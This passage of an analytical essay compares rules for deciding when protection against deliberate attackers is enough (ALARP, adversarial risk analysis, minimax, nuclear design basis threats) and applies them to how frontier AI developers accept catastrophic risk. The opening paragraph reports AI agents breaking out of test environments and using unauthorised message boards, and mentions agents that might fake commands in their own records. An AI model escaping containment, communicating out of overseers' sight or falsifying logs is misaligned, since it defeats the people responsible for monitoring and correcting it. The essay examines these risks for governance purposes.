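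Developers also have to notice incidents before they can count them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but an assessor who looked only at confirmed incidents in June might have concluded that the containment was working. OpenAI now recommends storing agents' records where nobody can alter them. This would protect the count from agents that learn to fake commands, but it would not have helped in June, when the signs were already there.

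## Rules for deciding when protection is enough

Even with better evidence about an adversary, the duty-holder must still decide when to stop adding precautions. Under ALARP, the duty-holder can stop when the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Any replacement for ALARP for deliberate threats also needs a stopping rule, because the duty-holder could always hire another guard or run another test.

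We can test the candidate rules on the earlier site with two routes. The expected rate is 0.1 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs £10m. A safeguard costing £200,000 a year lowers an attack's chance of success to 10 per cent, from 60 per cent on route A or 50 per cent on route B.

### Letting the attacker choose

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposes a defender–attacker–defender model. The defender chooses precautions, the attacker chooses an attack in light of them, and the defender then responds, for example by treating the casualties. Chance affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. The analyst works backwards, first finding the defender's best response to each attack, then the attacker's best attack against each set of precautions. The analyst can then compare the sets.

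Before accounting for the adversary's response, the yearly loss plus the cost of safeguards is £600,000 with no safeguards, £700,000 with safeguard A alone, £800,000 with safeguard B alone and £500,000 with both. A defender who wants the lowest total buys both and stops.

The last stage can change that answer. Suppose an emergency contract costing £50,000 a year would reduce the loss from a successful attack to £4m. The total would be £290,000 a year with the contract alone and £490,000 with the contract and both safeguards, so the cheapest plan is to let attackers in and recover quickly. ALARP could still require the safeguards, because as a package they would prevent another £200,000 of loss a year, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the duty-holder would have to spend up to £600,000 a year on them.

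Parnell and colleagues demonstrated the model on a bioterrorism problem with illustrative data, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not which biological defences are worth buying. They share the earlier objection to treating an attacker's choices as chance events. But according to the Newswise press release *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, they would keep probabilistic risk assessment for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

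They also claim that "assessing probabilities of attacker decisions will not increase our security". This is too strong if the model is used to decide when protection is enough. The model can predict which route an attacker will take, but in the two-route example the rate of 0.1 attacks a year comes from outside the model. At half that rate, no safeguards would cost £300,000 a year and both would cost £450,000, so the defender should buy neither. An analyst could include not attacking among the attacker's options, but would then have to know how many potential attackers there are and what each would gain by attacking.

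The model also fails if the analyst is wrong about what the attackers want. Suppose route B passes a police station and the attackers care most about escaping. They keep to route A even after the site protects it, so safeguard A alone brings the total down to £300,000. A defender who assumed they cared only about succeeding would waste £200,000 a year on safeguard B.

### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

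Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 for defenders who do not know the attacker's aims. The analyst describes the range of aims and beliefs that attackers might have, simulates many attackers from that range and works out what each would do. The analyst then uses the share of simulated attackers who choose each attack as the probability of that attack. The defender picks the precautions with the best expected result.

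Suppose 30 per cent of the imaginary attackers would switch to route B once route A had a safeguard, and the rest would carry on with route A. Safeguard A would then save £380,000 a year. Adding safeguard B would save another £120,000, which is less than safeguard B costs, so a duty-holder with a factor of 1 would stop at safeguard A. With a factor of 3, the limit for safeguard B is £360,000 and the duty-holder would need both.

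| Disproportion factor | Share of attackers who must switch before safeguard B passes |
|---|---:|
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 17% |
| 10 | More than 5% |

Adversarial risk analysis fits ALARP best of all the candidates. It produces an expected benefit that already allows for the attacker's response, and it requires the analyst to work through the attacker's decision, the step that Brown and Cox accused experts of skipping. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, unlike standard game theory, it does not assume common knowledge, where each side knows the other's aims and knows that the other side knows its own.

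According to the same article, the recurrent problem of decision analysis is judging how likely other people are to act in a particular way. Adversarial risk analysis breaks this problem into smaller questions, but someone still has to answer them. An early smallpox exercise, reprinted in the National Research Council's review, combined game theory with risk analysis by treating the total cost of each pairing of attack and defence as random. Its data were "preliminary and unvalidated". A computer can simulate 10,000 attackers from such data and calculate a percentage to one decimal place, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses used to produce it.

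Attackers may also try to predict the defender's analysis, so the analyst should perhaps simulate their prediction, then their prediction of that simulation, and so on. The analyst has to stop this regress somewhere, but the method does not specify where.

### Limiting the worst case

Under the minimax rule, the defender identifies the worst possible attack against each set of precautions and picks the set whose worst attack does the least harm. This avoids assigning probabilities to the attacker's choices. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, applies the rule to biological attacks. It divides a limited budget among possible defences to minimise the maximum risk from a terrorist's actions, measured for example by expected deaths.

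The method can handle problems of realistic size. The National Academies' copy of the paper refers to more than 100 studies in which military students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School examined infrastructure around the world. Such studies can locate the weakest point in an electricity grid but cannot show that real attackers would find it.

At the two-route site, an attack by the easier route costs £6m on average without safeguards. With £200,000 a year to spend, the defender buys safeguard A, which reduces the worst case to £5m. With £400,000, the defender buys both safeguards and reduces it to £1m. Suppose a patrol costing a further £300,000 a year would then halve an attack's chance of success on each route, to 5 per cent. With £700,000, the defender buys the patrol as well.

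Minimax therefore stops only when the budget is spent. Deciding whether £400,000 or £700,000 is a sensible budget requires a rough estimate of how often attacks happen, which minimax was meant to make unnecessary. A duty-holder under ALARP also cannot justify stopping by pointing to a small budget, because HSE ignores ability to pay. The worst case also covers only the attacks the analyst has listed. If there is a forgotten tunnel under the site, the true worst case is still £6m or more.

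### Settling for a result that is good enough

Robust satisficing starts with a result that the defender would accept, and looks for precautions that achieve it under as many assumptions as possible. ("Satisficing" means looking for something good enough instead of the best.)

Suppose the site's owner will accept an expected loss of £300,000 a year. With no safeguards, the site meets this target only at up to 0.05 attacks a year, half the current estimate. With safeguard A alone, it meets the target at up to 0.06 attacks a year if attackers switch routes, and up to 0.3 if they do not. With both safeguards, it meets the target at up to 0.3 attacks a year whether or not they switch. An owner who is unsure about the attack rate and about switching should therefore buy both safeguards, and does not need more.

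This rule works well with poor information because the owner does not have to believe any particular attack rate. It also improves on a sensitivity analysis that varies only the rate, because the analyst varies the attackers' behaviour too. But the owner has to choose both the target and the range of assumptions. If an expected loss of £600,000 a year were acceptable and the current estimate were certain, the site would need no safeguards. If the owner wanted to meet the £300,000 target even at one attack a year, the two safeguards and the patrol together would not be enough, because they would leave an expected loss of £500,000.

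### Making attacks too expensive

A defender can instead aim to make attacks not worth carrying out. For *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, Derbyshire (2022) observed and interviewed professionals who break into systems, and concluded that cyber attackers consider time, money and risk to themselves. His framework helps an assessor estimate the time and money needed for a particular sequence of attack steps. He developed it because assessors have much better data on their own weaknesses than on threats, so they often speculate about the attackers.

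Derbyshire proposes attacker cost as an input to risk assessment. To turn it into a stopping rule, the defender also needs to set a minimum for the attacker's average cost per success. Suppose that each attempt on the two-route site costs an attacker £30,000, and that a success costs an average of £50,000 by route A, £60,000 by route B and £300,000 by either route once it has a safeguard. If the minimum is £200,000, the site needs both safeguards, because with safeguard A alone attackers can still succeed by route B for £60,000.

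The target cost of an attack has to be higher than the attacker's gain. Past ransom payments give some idea of a criminal's gain, but no sum of money is likely to be a reliable limit for a terrorist who is prepared to die. Attack costs can also fall quickly, as they have for jailbreaks now that a computer can search for them automatically.

Attacker cost also leaves out what protection costs the defender. A £200,000 target would require both safeguards even if they cost £5m a year, and would not require the patrol even if it cost only £100. A duty-holder would therefore still need another test of whether the protection is worth its price.

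### Stating the threat in advance

Nuclear security relies on a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a site must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to write one in its guidance for member states, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021).

Officials start with a national assessment of the threats to nuclear material. They may leave out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological harm, but they should be cautious about leaving out a capable group merely because it seems to lack motive. Existing defences are not a reason to leave out a group, since an operator might later remove those defences. Officials then combine the remaining adversaries into a few credible types, without simply adding together the most extreme features of each. The final description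 includes the number of attackers, their weapons, explosives and tools, whether they have help from an insider, and whether they are willing to die.

Officials consider cost while settling this description. The IAEA advises them to weigh the benefit of the facility and the harm from a successful attack against the cost of protection, and to compare these with the figures for other dangerous targets, such as stores of chemicals or explosives. It notes that caution is likely to raise the assumed capabilities, while cost–benefit considerations might lower them. When the state decides how strong an attacker to plan for, it therefore does much of the weighing that ALARP leaves to the duty-holder.

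The operator then turns the description into attack scenarios. Each scenario gives a route, the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance that sensors detect the attackers. Suppose the stated attackers need two minutes to get from the fence to a storeroom and six minutes to break in. If a sensor always detects them at the fence and guards arrive within seven minutes, the guards have at least a minute to spare. If the guards can also defeat the attackers, the site is protected enough, and faster guards would not change that result.

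A site can also go from passing to failing suddenly. If the attackers obtained a tool that let them break into the storeroom in four minutes, they would finish a minute before the guards arrived. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a significant event. It also notes that a new facility may save money in the long run by preparing for stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because later upgrades can be expensive.

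The security levels in ISA/IEC 62443, which also describe an attacker, have the same durability problem. The plant's operator chooses the security level, whereas the state approves a design basis threat.

### Whether ALARP applies to nuclear security

The British design basis threat is a government document with restricted access. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) says the government reviews it every year and revises it every three years. Operators must use it to design and test their protection, and send certain security plans to ONR for approval. Since 2017, ONR has judged these plans by the security outcome they achieve instead of prescribing each measure. The required outcome depends on how serious theft or sabotage would be, and the tables that define it are also secret.

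Safety and security law impose separate duties on a nuclear operator. ONR says theft and sabotage would "not normally be considered" in deciding which preventive or protective measures are reasonably practicable for safety. An operator therefore does not usually need to work out whether safety law requires a stronger door against burglars. However, both its safety and security assessments should consider how to limit the consequences of an attack. For example, keeping less radioactive material on site would reduce the harm from both accidents and sabotage.

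The test for security is proportionality. ONR's fundamental expectation is that a plan should show that the operator manages risks proportionately, that security is adequate and that the site follows good practice. ONR does not mention gross disproportion in this expectation, and the word "proportionate" does not specify how far cost may exceed benefit. *Ways of Working* (2025), UK government guidance on applying ALARP in the nuclear industry, also calls for "proportionate regulation".

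Nuclear security is stricter than the ALARP calculation for plants that are close to shutting down. If a plant had two years left to run instead of 20, the calculated benefit of a new barrier would fall by 90 per cent, and the operator could more easily refuse to pay for it. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a short remaining life as a reason for missing a proportionate security outcome. They should accept a plan that relies mainly on this argument only if the operator has irrevocably fixed the closing date and the level of security is suitable.

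An operator that meets the design basis threat must still consider improvements. ONR expects this however high the operator's standards are, because adversaries may learn to defeat existing technology. This duty is useful protection against complacency, but it does not require the operator to adopt every improvement it considers. The operator should record the options it rejected and justify its choice, and an inspector then has to judge whether the result is proportionate.

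Testing whether a site could withstand the stated attackers adds further uncertainty. Exercises with real guards are expensive, and the American defence and energy departments use computer simulations extensively. ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision making* (2024) reports that only a limited number of British nuclear operators had used such software, as a supplement to older methods, and that Britain had no regulatory guidance specifically on using it.

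### Attacks beyond the stated threat

A site that can stop four armed attackers might still fall to ten. The IAEA makes the state mainly responsible for attackers beyond the design basis threat. The operator's defences may give some protection, and the operator may have to help the state stop the attack or limit the damage. ONR expects operators' emergency plans to cover severe attacks beyond that threat, including how outside agencies would deploy.

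This division makes sense, since a power company cannot keep an army. But making the state responsible does not ensure that its forces arrive in time. If the ten attackers need eight minutes and soldiers need an hour, the state can in practice only deal with the consequences. The people who live nearby bear much of the harm, whoever was responsible for preventing it.

Operators also have an interest in where the boundary lies. The IAEA recommends asking them about the threats they face and the cost of protecting against them. This is reasonable because they know their sites, but every capability that officials remove from the threat description saves an operator money and leaves the state with more to protect against. ALARP has no such boundary, so a £1,000 precaution that would greatly reduce the harm ten attackers could do may be worth requiring at that price, even if the design basis threat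 assumes four.

### What each rule would require

How much protection the two-route site needs depends on the rule and often on the inputs to that rule. The table also includes the £300,000 patrol, which can be added once both safeguards are in place and would prevent another £50,000 of loss a year. For the design basis threat, suppose the stated attackers must not succeed more than one time in five.

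| Rule | Input that determines where it stops | Safeguards required | Patrol required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, one measure at a time, no reassessment | Factor of 1 | None | No |
| ALARP, starting with A and then reassessing B | Factor of 3 | A and B | No |
| The same | Factor of 10 | A and B | Yes |
| Defender–attacker–defender model | Lowest total cost | A and B | No |
| Adversarial risk analysis, 30% of attackers switch | Factor of 1 | A | No |
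| The same | Factor of 3 | A and B | No |
| Minimax | Budget of £200,000 | A | No |
| The same | Budget of £700,000 | A and B | Yes |
| Robust satisficing | Loss of at most £300,000, even at twice the estimated attack rate | A and B | No |
| Attacker-cost target | £200,000 for each success | A and B | No |
| Design basis threat | Attackers who know only route A | A | No |
| The same | Attackers who scout both routes | A and B | No |

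Most of these rules can justify both safeguards, which is reassuring because the pair saves more than it costs if attackers switch. The rules differ much more on when to stop adding protection. Somebody has to choose the factor, budget, target or stated attacker, and a duty-holder who is free to choose can often get the answer it wants. This is the best argument for having the state or a regulator set that input, as happens with the design basis threat.

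### Whether ALARP needs a replacement

Defenders of ALARP can reply that these rules do not compete with it. "Reasonably practicable" is a legal standard, and neither Parliament nor the judges in *Edwards* specified a mathematical method for meeting it. HSE bases most of its judgements on good practice. A duty-holder could therefore use any of these rules to argue that it has done enough.

This reply is right about the methods that estimate a safeguard's benefit. A defender–attacker–defender model or an adversarial risk analysis can estimate the benefit, B, in HSE's formula, as long as someone provides a rate of attack. These methods correct the assumption that attackers will not respond, without changing the law.

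The reply works less well for methods with their own stopping point. Suppose the site has both safeguards and could buy better locks for £5,000 a year, lowering the chance of a successful attack on either route from 10 to 8 per cent. The locks would save £20,000 a year, so ALARP requires them even without a disproportion factor. An owner who used robust satisficing could refuse them because the £300,000 target had already been met. So could an owner who had met the attacker-cost target or could already withstand the stated attackers. These methods can help identify good practice, but meeting a target does not prove that every remaining precaution is unreasonable.

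### Gross disproportion without a probability

A more serious objection is that "grossly disproportionate" has no clear meaning if nobody knows how likely an attack is. At the two-route site, both safeguards together reduce the average loss from an attack by £5m, from £6m to £1m, and cost £400,000 a year. Whether that cost is disproportionate depends on how often attacks happen:

| Disproportion factor | The duty-holder may refuse the pair if attacks are less frequent than |
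|---|---:|
| 1 | Once in 12.5 years |
| 3 | Once in 37.5 years |
| 10 | Once in 125 years |

As with the theatre's doors, anyone who refuses the pair is therefore making a claim about the attack rate. But the duty-holder does not need an exact rate. It must buy both safeguards under any of these factors if every credible estimate is higher than once in 12.5 years, and may refuse them under any if every estimate is lower than once in 125 years. The judges in *Edwards* decided the case without a figure, and many cases will be as clear. The objection therefore succeeds only when the credible range includes the threshold, as it would if experts could say only that attacks come between once in 20 and once in 1,000 years. A better model of how attackers choose between the routes would not narrow that range.

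In such a case, the result may depend on who has to prove what. With a factor of 10, a range of once in 20 to once in 1,000 years would probably not be enough for a defendant under the 1974 Act, who has the burden of proof. Under the 2025 Act, the regulator must be satisfied that there was a breach, so the same uncertainty would help the owner. A nuclear operator must persuade ONR to approve its security plan, but the government has already decided which attackers the plan must deal with.

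## Safety and security approaches to accepting catastrophic AI risk

Unlike nuclear operators, the developers of the most capable AI models largely choose which attackers they must withstand. Apart from what a few new laws require, they also decide how much risk may remain when they release a model. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with authority, to proceed with that remaining risk. Safety regulators and security officials approach risk acceptance differently, and AI companies have borrowed from both.

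### A published limit or an official's signature

In safety practice, a public body states how much risk is tolerable, and whoever creates the risk must justify the risk that remains. For example, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. A site within this limit must still reduce its risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Because the limit is published, anyone can argue that it is too lax.

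In security practice, organisations list the threats, restrict who can see the list, and ask a named official to accept the risk that remains after defences are in place. Before an American federal agency puts a computer system into use, a senior "authorising official" must accept the remaining risk, including the risk to other organisations and to the country. The people affected seldom learn what the official accepted, because publishing a list of the remaining weaknesses would help attackers.

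Academic definitions often separate safety from security by intention, with security dealing with deliberate harm. Jore (2019), in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*, points out that intention plays a part in safety too, for example when a worker removes a machine guard to finish a job sooner. For risk acceptance, it is more useful to ask whether publishing the reasoning makes the risk worse. A burglar can use a published guard rota, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate does not make the pump fail more often.

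### Norway's two definitions of risk

The two approaches also treat likelihood differently, and Norway's national standards reflect this difference. NS 5814, a general standard from 2008, defined risk by the probability and consequences of an unwanted event. NS 5832, a 2014 standard for deliberate acts, defined it by the relationship between a threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat. An analyst who follows NS 5832 assesses value, threat and vulnerability, and need not give a probability.

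Supporters of the newer definition could point to the attacks of 22 July 2011, when a right-wing extremist's van bomb killed eight people at the government offices in Oslo. The authorities had decided years earlier to close the street to traffic but had not finished doing so. Such a delay looks harmless when the yearly probability of an attack is tiny. However, the failure was mainly in carrying out the decision, and a different definition of risk might not have sped up the closure.

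Critics replied that assessing a "threat" still involves judging its likelihood. Suppose a jeweller's shop has strong locks but would not survive a missile. Any sensible analyst would rate the missile threat as low, mainly because nobody is likely to fire one at a jeweller. An analyst who looked only at value and vulnerability would instead worry most about missiles.

*On the Application of the Safety-II Concept in a Security Context* (2019) offers a compromise that combines the threat to something of value, its vulnerability given the owner's ability to cope, and the uncertainty about both, including whether the attack will happen. This is more honest than leaving likelihood out, since a duty-holder can record a wide range instead of inventing a figure. However, it gives no guidance on what to do when the range is too wide to support a decision.

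### Which approach suits AI

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that AI needs both approaches. The two disciplines developed separately and use the same words differently. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may think of this as safety work, but a jailbreak turns it into a security problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also calls for a single framework, in which testers look for both accidental failures and deliberate attacks, and monitors watch for both. This is sensible advice about finding risks, but it leaves open who should accept them. The two traditions are hard to merge on that question because safety depends on publishing the reasoning behind a decision, while security depends on restricting it.

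The case for a security approach is strongest for misuse and theft. A developer has no more control over a stolen copy of a model than over a published one. Theft cannot be predicted from failure rates in past operation, and publishing an account of the developer's defences might help someone steal the model.

The British government made a broader argument of this kind in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the government had cut bias from the institute's remit. The objection has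 merit because a biased system that wrongly refuses people benefits can do a lot of harm without any attacker. The AI Security Institute kept some work that does not fit neatly under either safety or security, such as research on whether people could lose control of AI systems.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, regard a risk threshold as a measure of how much exposure a society is willing to withstand. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the setting of these thresholds, and have justified looser ones by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism" because it replaces established methods and terms with vague ones. Their main concern is military use, where they expect weaker thresholds to damage the national security that the arms-race argument is supposed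 to protect.

The warning applies well to a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival might get ahead. It is less persuasive as an argument against security methods in general. Britain's nuclear operators must satisfy both a secret design basis threat and a safety regulator, and neither duty weakens the other. Established thresholds also cannot settle everything, because HSE set its limit of once in 5,000 years for industrial sites, and nobody has agreed an equivalent for a model that millions of people use in different countries.

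### Who might steal the weights

Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gave developers a way to describe the thieves in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They then defined five security levels by the kind of operation that each should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
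|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1m |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10m |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1bn |

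Each level works like a design basis threat, except that RAND published it, so outsiders can ask a company which level it has reached without asking for details of its security. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that reaching it would require help from governments.

The levels do not specify how often attacks occur, so they do not show which one a developer should choose. Suppose a stolen model would lead to £10bn of harm, and moving from level 3 to level 4 would cost £200m a year. If level 4 would stop every theft that level 3 would miss, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would require the move when such thefts would otherwise happen more than once in 50 years. With a disproportion factor of 10, the threshold is once in 500 years. A company that stays at level 3 because of the cost is therefore claiming that such thefts would be rarer than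 the threshold, which depends on how much foreign states want its model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead lists encryption, approval by several people, access logs, staff screening, penetration tests and certificates under general information security standards. Insiders are the only attackers it singles out, so readers cannot tell whether these controls are meant to stop a syndicate or a state. Some of this detail was probably left out deliberately, but naming a RAND level would reveal little that a capable state could use, and it would give the public something to check.

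### What the rules say

Four sets of rules show how developers now decide whether to accept catastrophic risk. The first two rows in this table share some working methods, since OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for the European Union's Code:

| Rule | Condition for going ahead | Where the limit comes from | Part played by other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | Measurable tiers that the company defines, with a safety margin | Comparison with a model already judged safe can reduce the work |
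| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | High and Critical capability thresholds | A rival's weaker safeguards can justify lower ones |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 | No unconditional promise to pause | Published roadmaps and risk reports | Whether Anthropic would pause depends on its lead |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Risks reduced to "manageable levels" | Critical capability levels | Adoption may depend on what others do |

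The EU Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. A signatory has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also set a security goal that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. The Code therefore combines a safety approach to releasing the model with a security approach to protecting the weights. Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, although regulators can question them.

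To specify the criteria for accepting risk, OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" and whether its safeguards are proportionate to the risk. It has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that justification fail. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. An employer prosecuted in Britain faces a similar burden, because uncertainty about whether the employer did enough counts against it.

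The same document describes when OpenAI will reconsider its decision. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will not consider an update necessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. Safeguards usually decay because someone finds a new jailbreak, which leaves capabilities unchanged and so would not trigger an update under this rule. OpenAI separately promises to update a report when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, but this helps only if somebody at OpenAI has noticed the jailbreak.

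### OpenAI's threshold for stopping

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1bn. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel biological weapon.

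These thresholds describe the people a model could help, whereas a design basis threat describes the people safeguards must stop. A developer could correctly conclude that its model helps novices and still not know whether its filter would stop a novice who has bought a jailbreak from an expert. OpenAI addresses this gap by asking for a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a minimum score, but it does not publish general minimums. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

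The Critical threshold looks more like a fixed limit. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cyber security. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no new rule for accepting risk.

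The threshold had an effect, since OpenAI held back a good deal of work that August, including its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the existing Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework for safety cases in training. The limit has therefore been a condition that OpenAI both sets and judges for itself. This is better than no condition, but much weaker than a limit set by a regulator with nothing to gain from the release.

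An earlier dispute shows why it can matter who has the right to interpret a rule. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model at the High level in cyber security. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods. The 2025 text offers some support for both readings. Its description of the danger mentions long-range autonomy, but its list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without repeating that condition. If HSE and a refinery disagreed about such a sentence, a court could decide between them, whereas in this dispute OpenAI's own reading prevailed.

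### When a rival is less careful

The *Preparedness Framework* uses two conflicting baselines. To decide whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. This stops the threshold from rising each time a new model makes dangerous help more common. But when OpenAI's advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models and those models' safeguards.

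OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the policy more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already done so.

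Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of misuse and the rival's stop 20 per cent. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 50 per cent and remain far more protective than the rival. How much the overall risk rises depends on how many of the people OpenAI blocks would move to the rival, which is hard to estimate from the research on displacement. If 100 people a year try to misuse OpenAI's model and all those it blocks move to the rival, 20 per cent of them fail there too. The original safeguards then stop 19 people for good and the weaker ones stop 10. If the blocked people give up instead, the figures are 95 and 50. OpenAI could defend the change much more easily in the first case.

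HSE would not let a refinery remove a working shutdown system just because the refinery next door has none. The operator would have to show that keeping the system costs grossly more than it is worth.

Anthropic has also made its commitments depend on competitors. Version 3.0 of what Anthropic (2026) calls its "voluntary framework" took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also separates Anthropic's recommendations for the industry from the company's own roadmap and risk reports.

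This is a large change in how the company accepts risk. A pledge to pause works like a limit on tolerable risk, since it applies whatever the cost. A risk report lets outsiders see the remaining risk but does not by itself prevent the company from accepting it. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, nevertheless prefers honesty about the constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". GovAI thinks the reports will make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

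The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework combines capability limits with named types of attacker. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model, and it ties protection of the weights to RAND's security levels. It recommends about level 2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. A model that helps novices make weapons thus gets protection only against fairly ordinary hackers, which seems low if a criminal syndicate would pay for it. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

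Attackers can switch between models, just as they can choose between two routes into one site. This is a reason to assess the developers' safeguards together, which no developer can do alone. When each company makes its promise depend on what the others do, the least careful company has the most influence over the result.

None of these comparisons balances cost against risk reduction as ALARP requires. OpenAI comes closest when it asks its advisers to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI thereby recognises that safeguards have costs, but it doesn't specify how far a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit before the company may refuse it.

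### ALARP below a fixed limit

HSE's approach of setting a fixed limit and applying ALARP below it could also work for AI, but a limit on likelihood would be difficult to write.

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year, which is an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year if the accident kills exactly 50. If an AI-assisted attack would kill a million people, keeping the expected toll that low would require a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100 million, which no amount of testing could demonstrate. A limit for each developer would also be misleading, because 20 developers that each had a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster would together cause one about every 250 years.

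A limit on capability is easier to check. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory task without knowing how many novices want to kill people. Such a limit addresses conditional risk, as the advice to British venues does. But it may stop a useful model that nobody would misuse, or allow a slightly weaker one that thousands of people would misuse. A regulator would need at least a rough view of the threat to set the limit well.

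ALARP would still be useful below the limit. Suppose a model has passed its developer's test, and a further safeguard costing £1m a year would halve the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At £2m a death, such an attack would cost £20bn. With a factor of 1, the developer would have to add the safeguard if the yearly chance of attack was above 1 in 10,000, and with a factor of 10 if it was above 1 in 100,000. Under a rule that requires only "sufficiently" minimised risk, the developer could decline without claiming that the chance was below either figure.

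A limit is also needed to stop a model's commercial value from justifying too much risk. The cost of a precaution includes any delay, which can be enormously expensive for a popular model. If a month's delay would cost £2bn and lower the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 20,000, the benefit is £100m. Even if ALARP required spending up to 10 times the benefit, the developer would have to spend only £1bn, so it could refuse to wait. A developer with a less profitable model would have to accept the delay to achieve the same reduction in risk. HSE avoids the worst form of this problem by refusing to let any cost justify an intolerable risk.

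The cost-benefit calculation is least reliable for the largest disasters. Suppose a loss of control could kill ten million people, which at £2m a death is a loss of £20tn, and experts put the yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. Halving that chance would be worth between £100,000 and £1bn a year. A disproportion factor of ten would multiply both figures by ten, so the higher would still be 10,000 times the lower. For human extinction, a value per death also leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and people disagree deeply about how to count them. Decisions about such disasters therefore have to rest mainly on the limit on tolerable risk, though ALARP can still require precautions cheap enough to be justified even at the bottom of the range.

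### Who may accept a risk for everyone

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI said that models need a safety review before they move from research to internal use and then to public release. It said the advisory group "may" review these decisions, but did not commit it to doing so. For European purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk.

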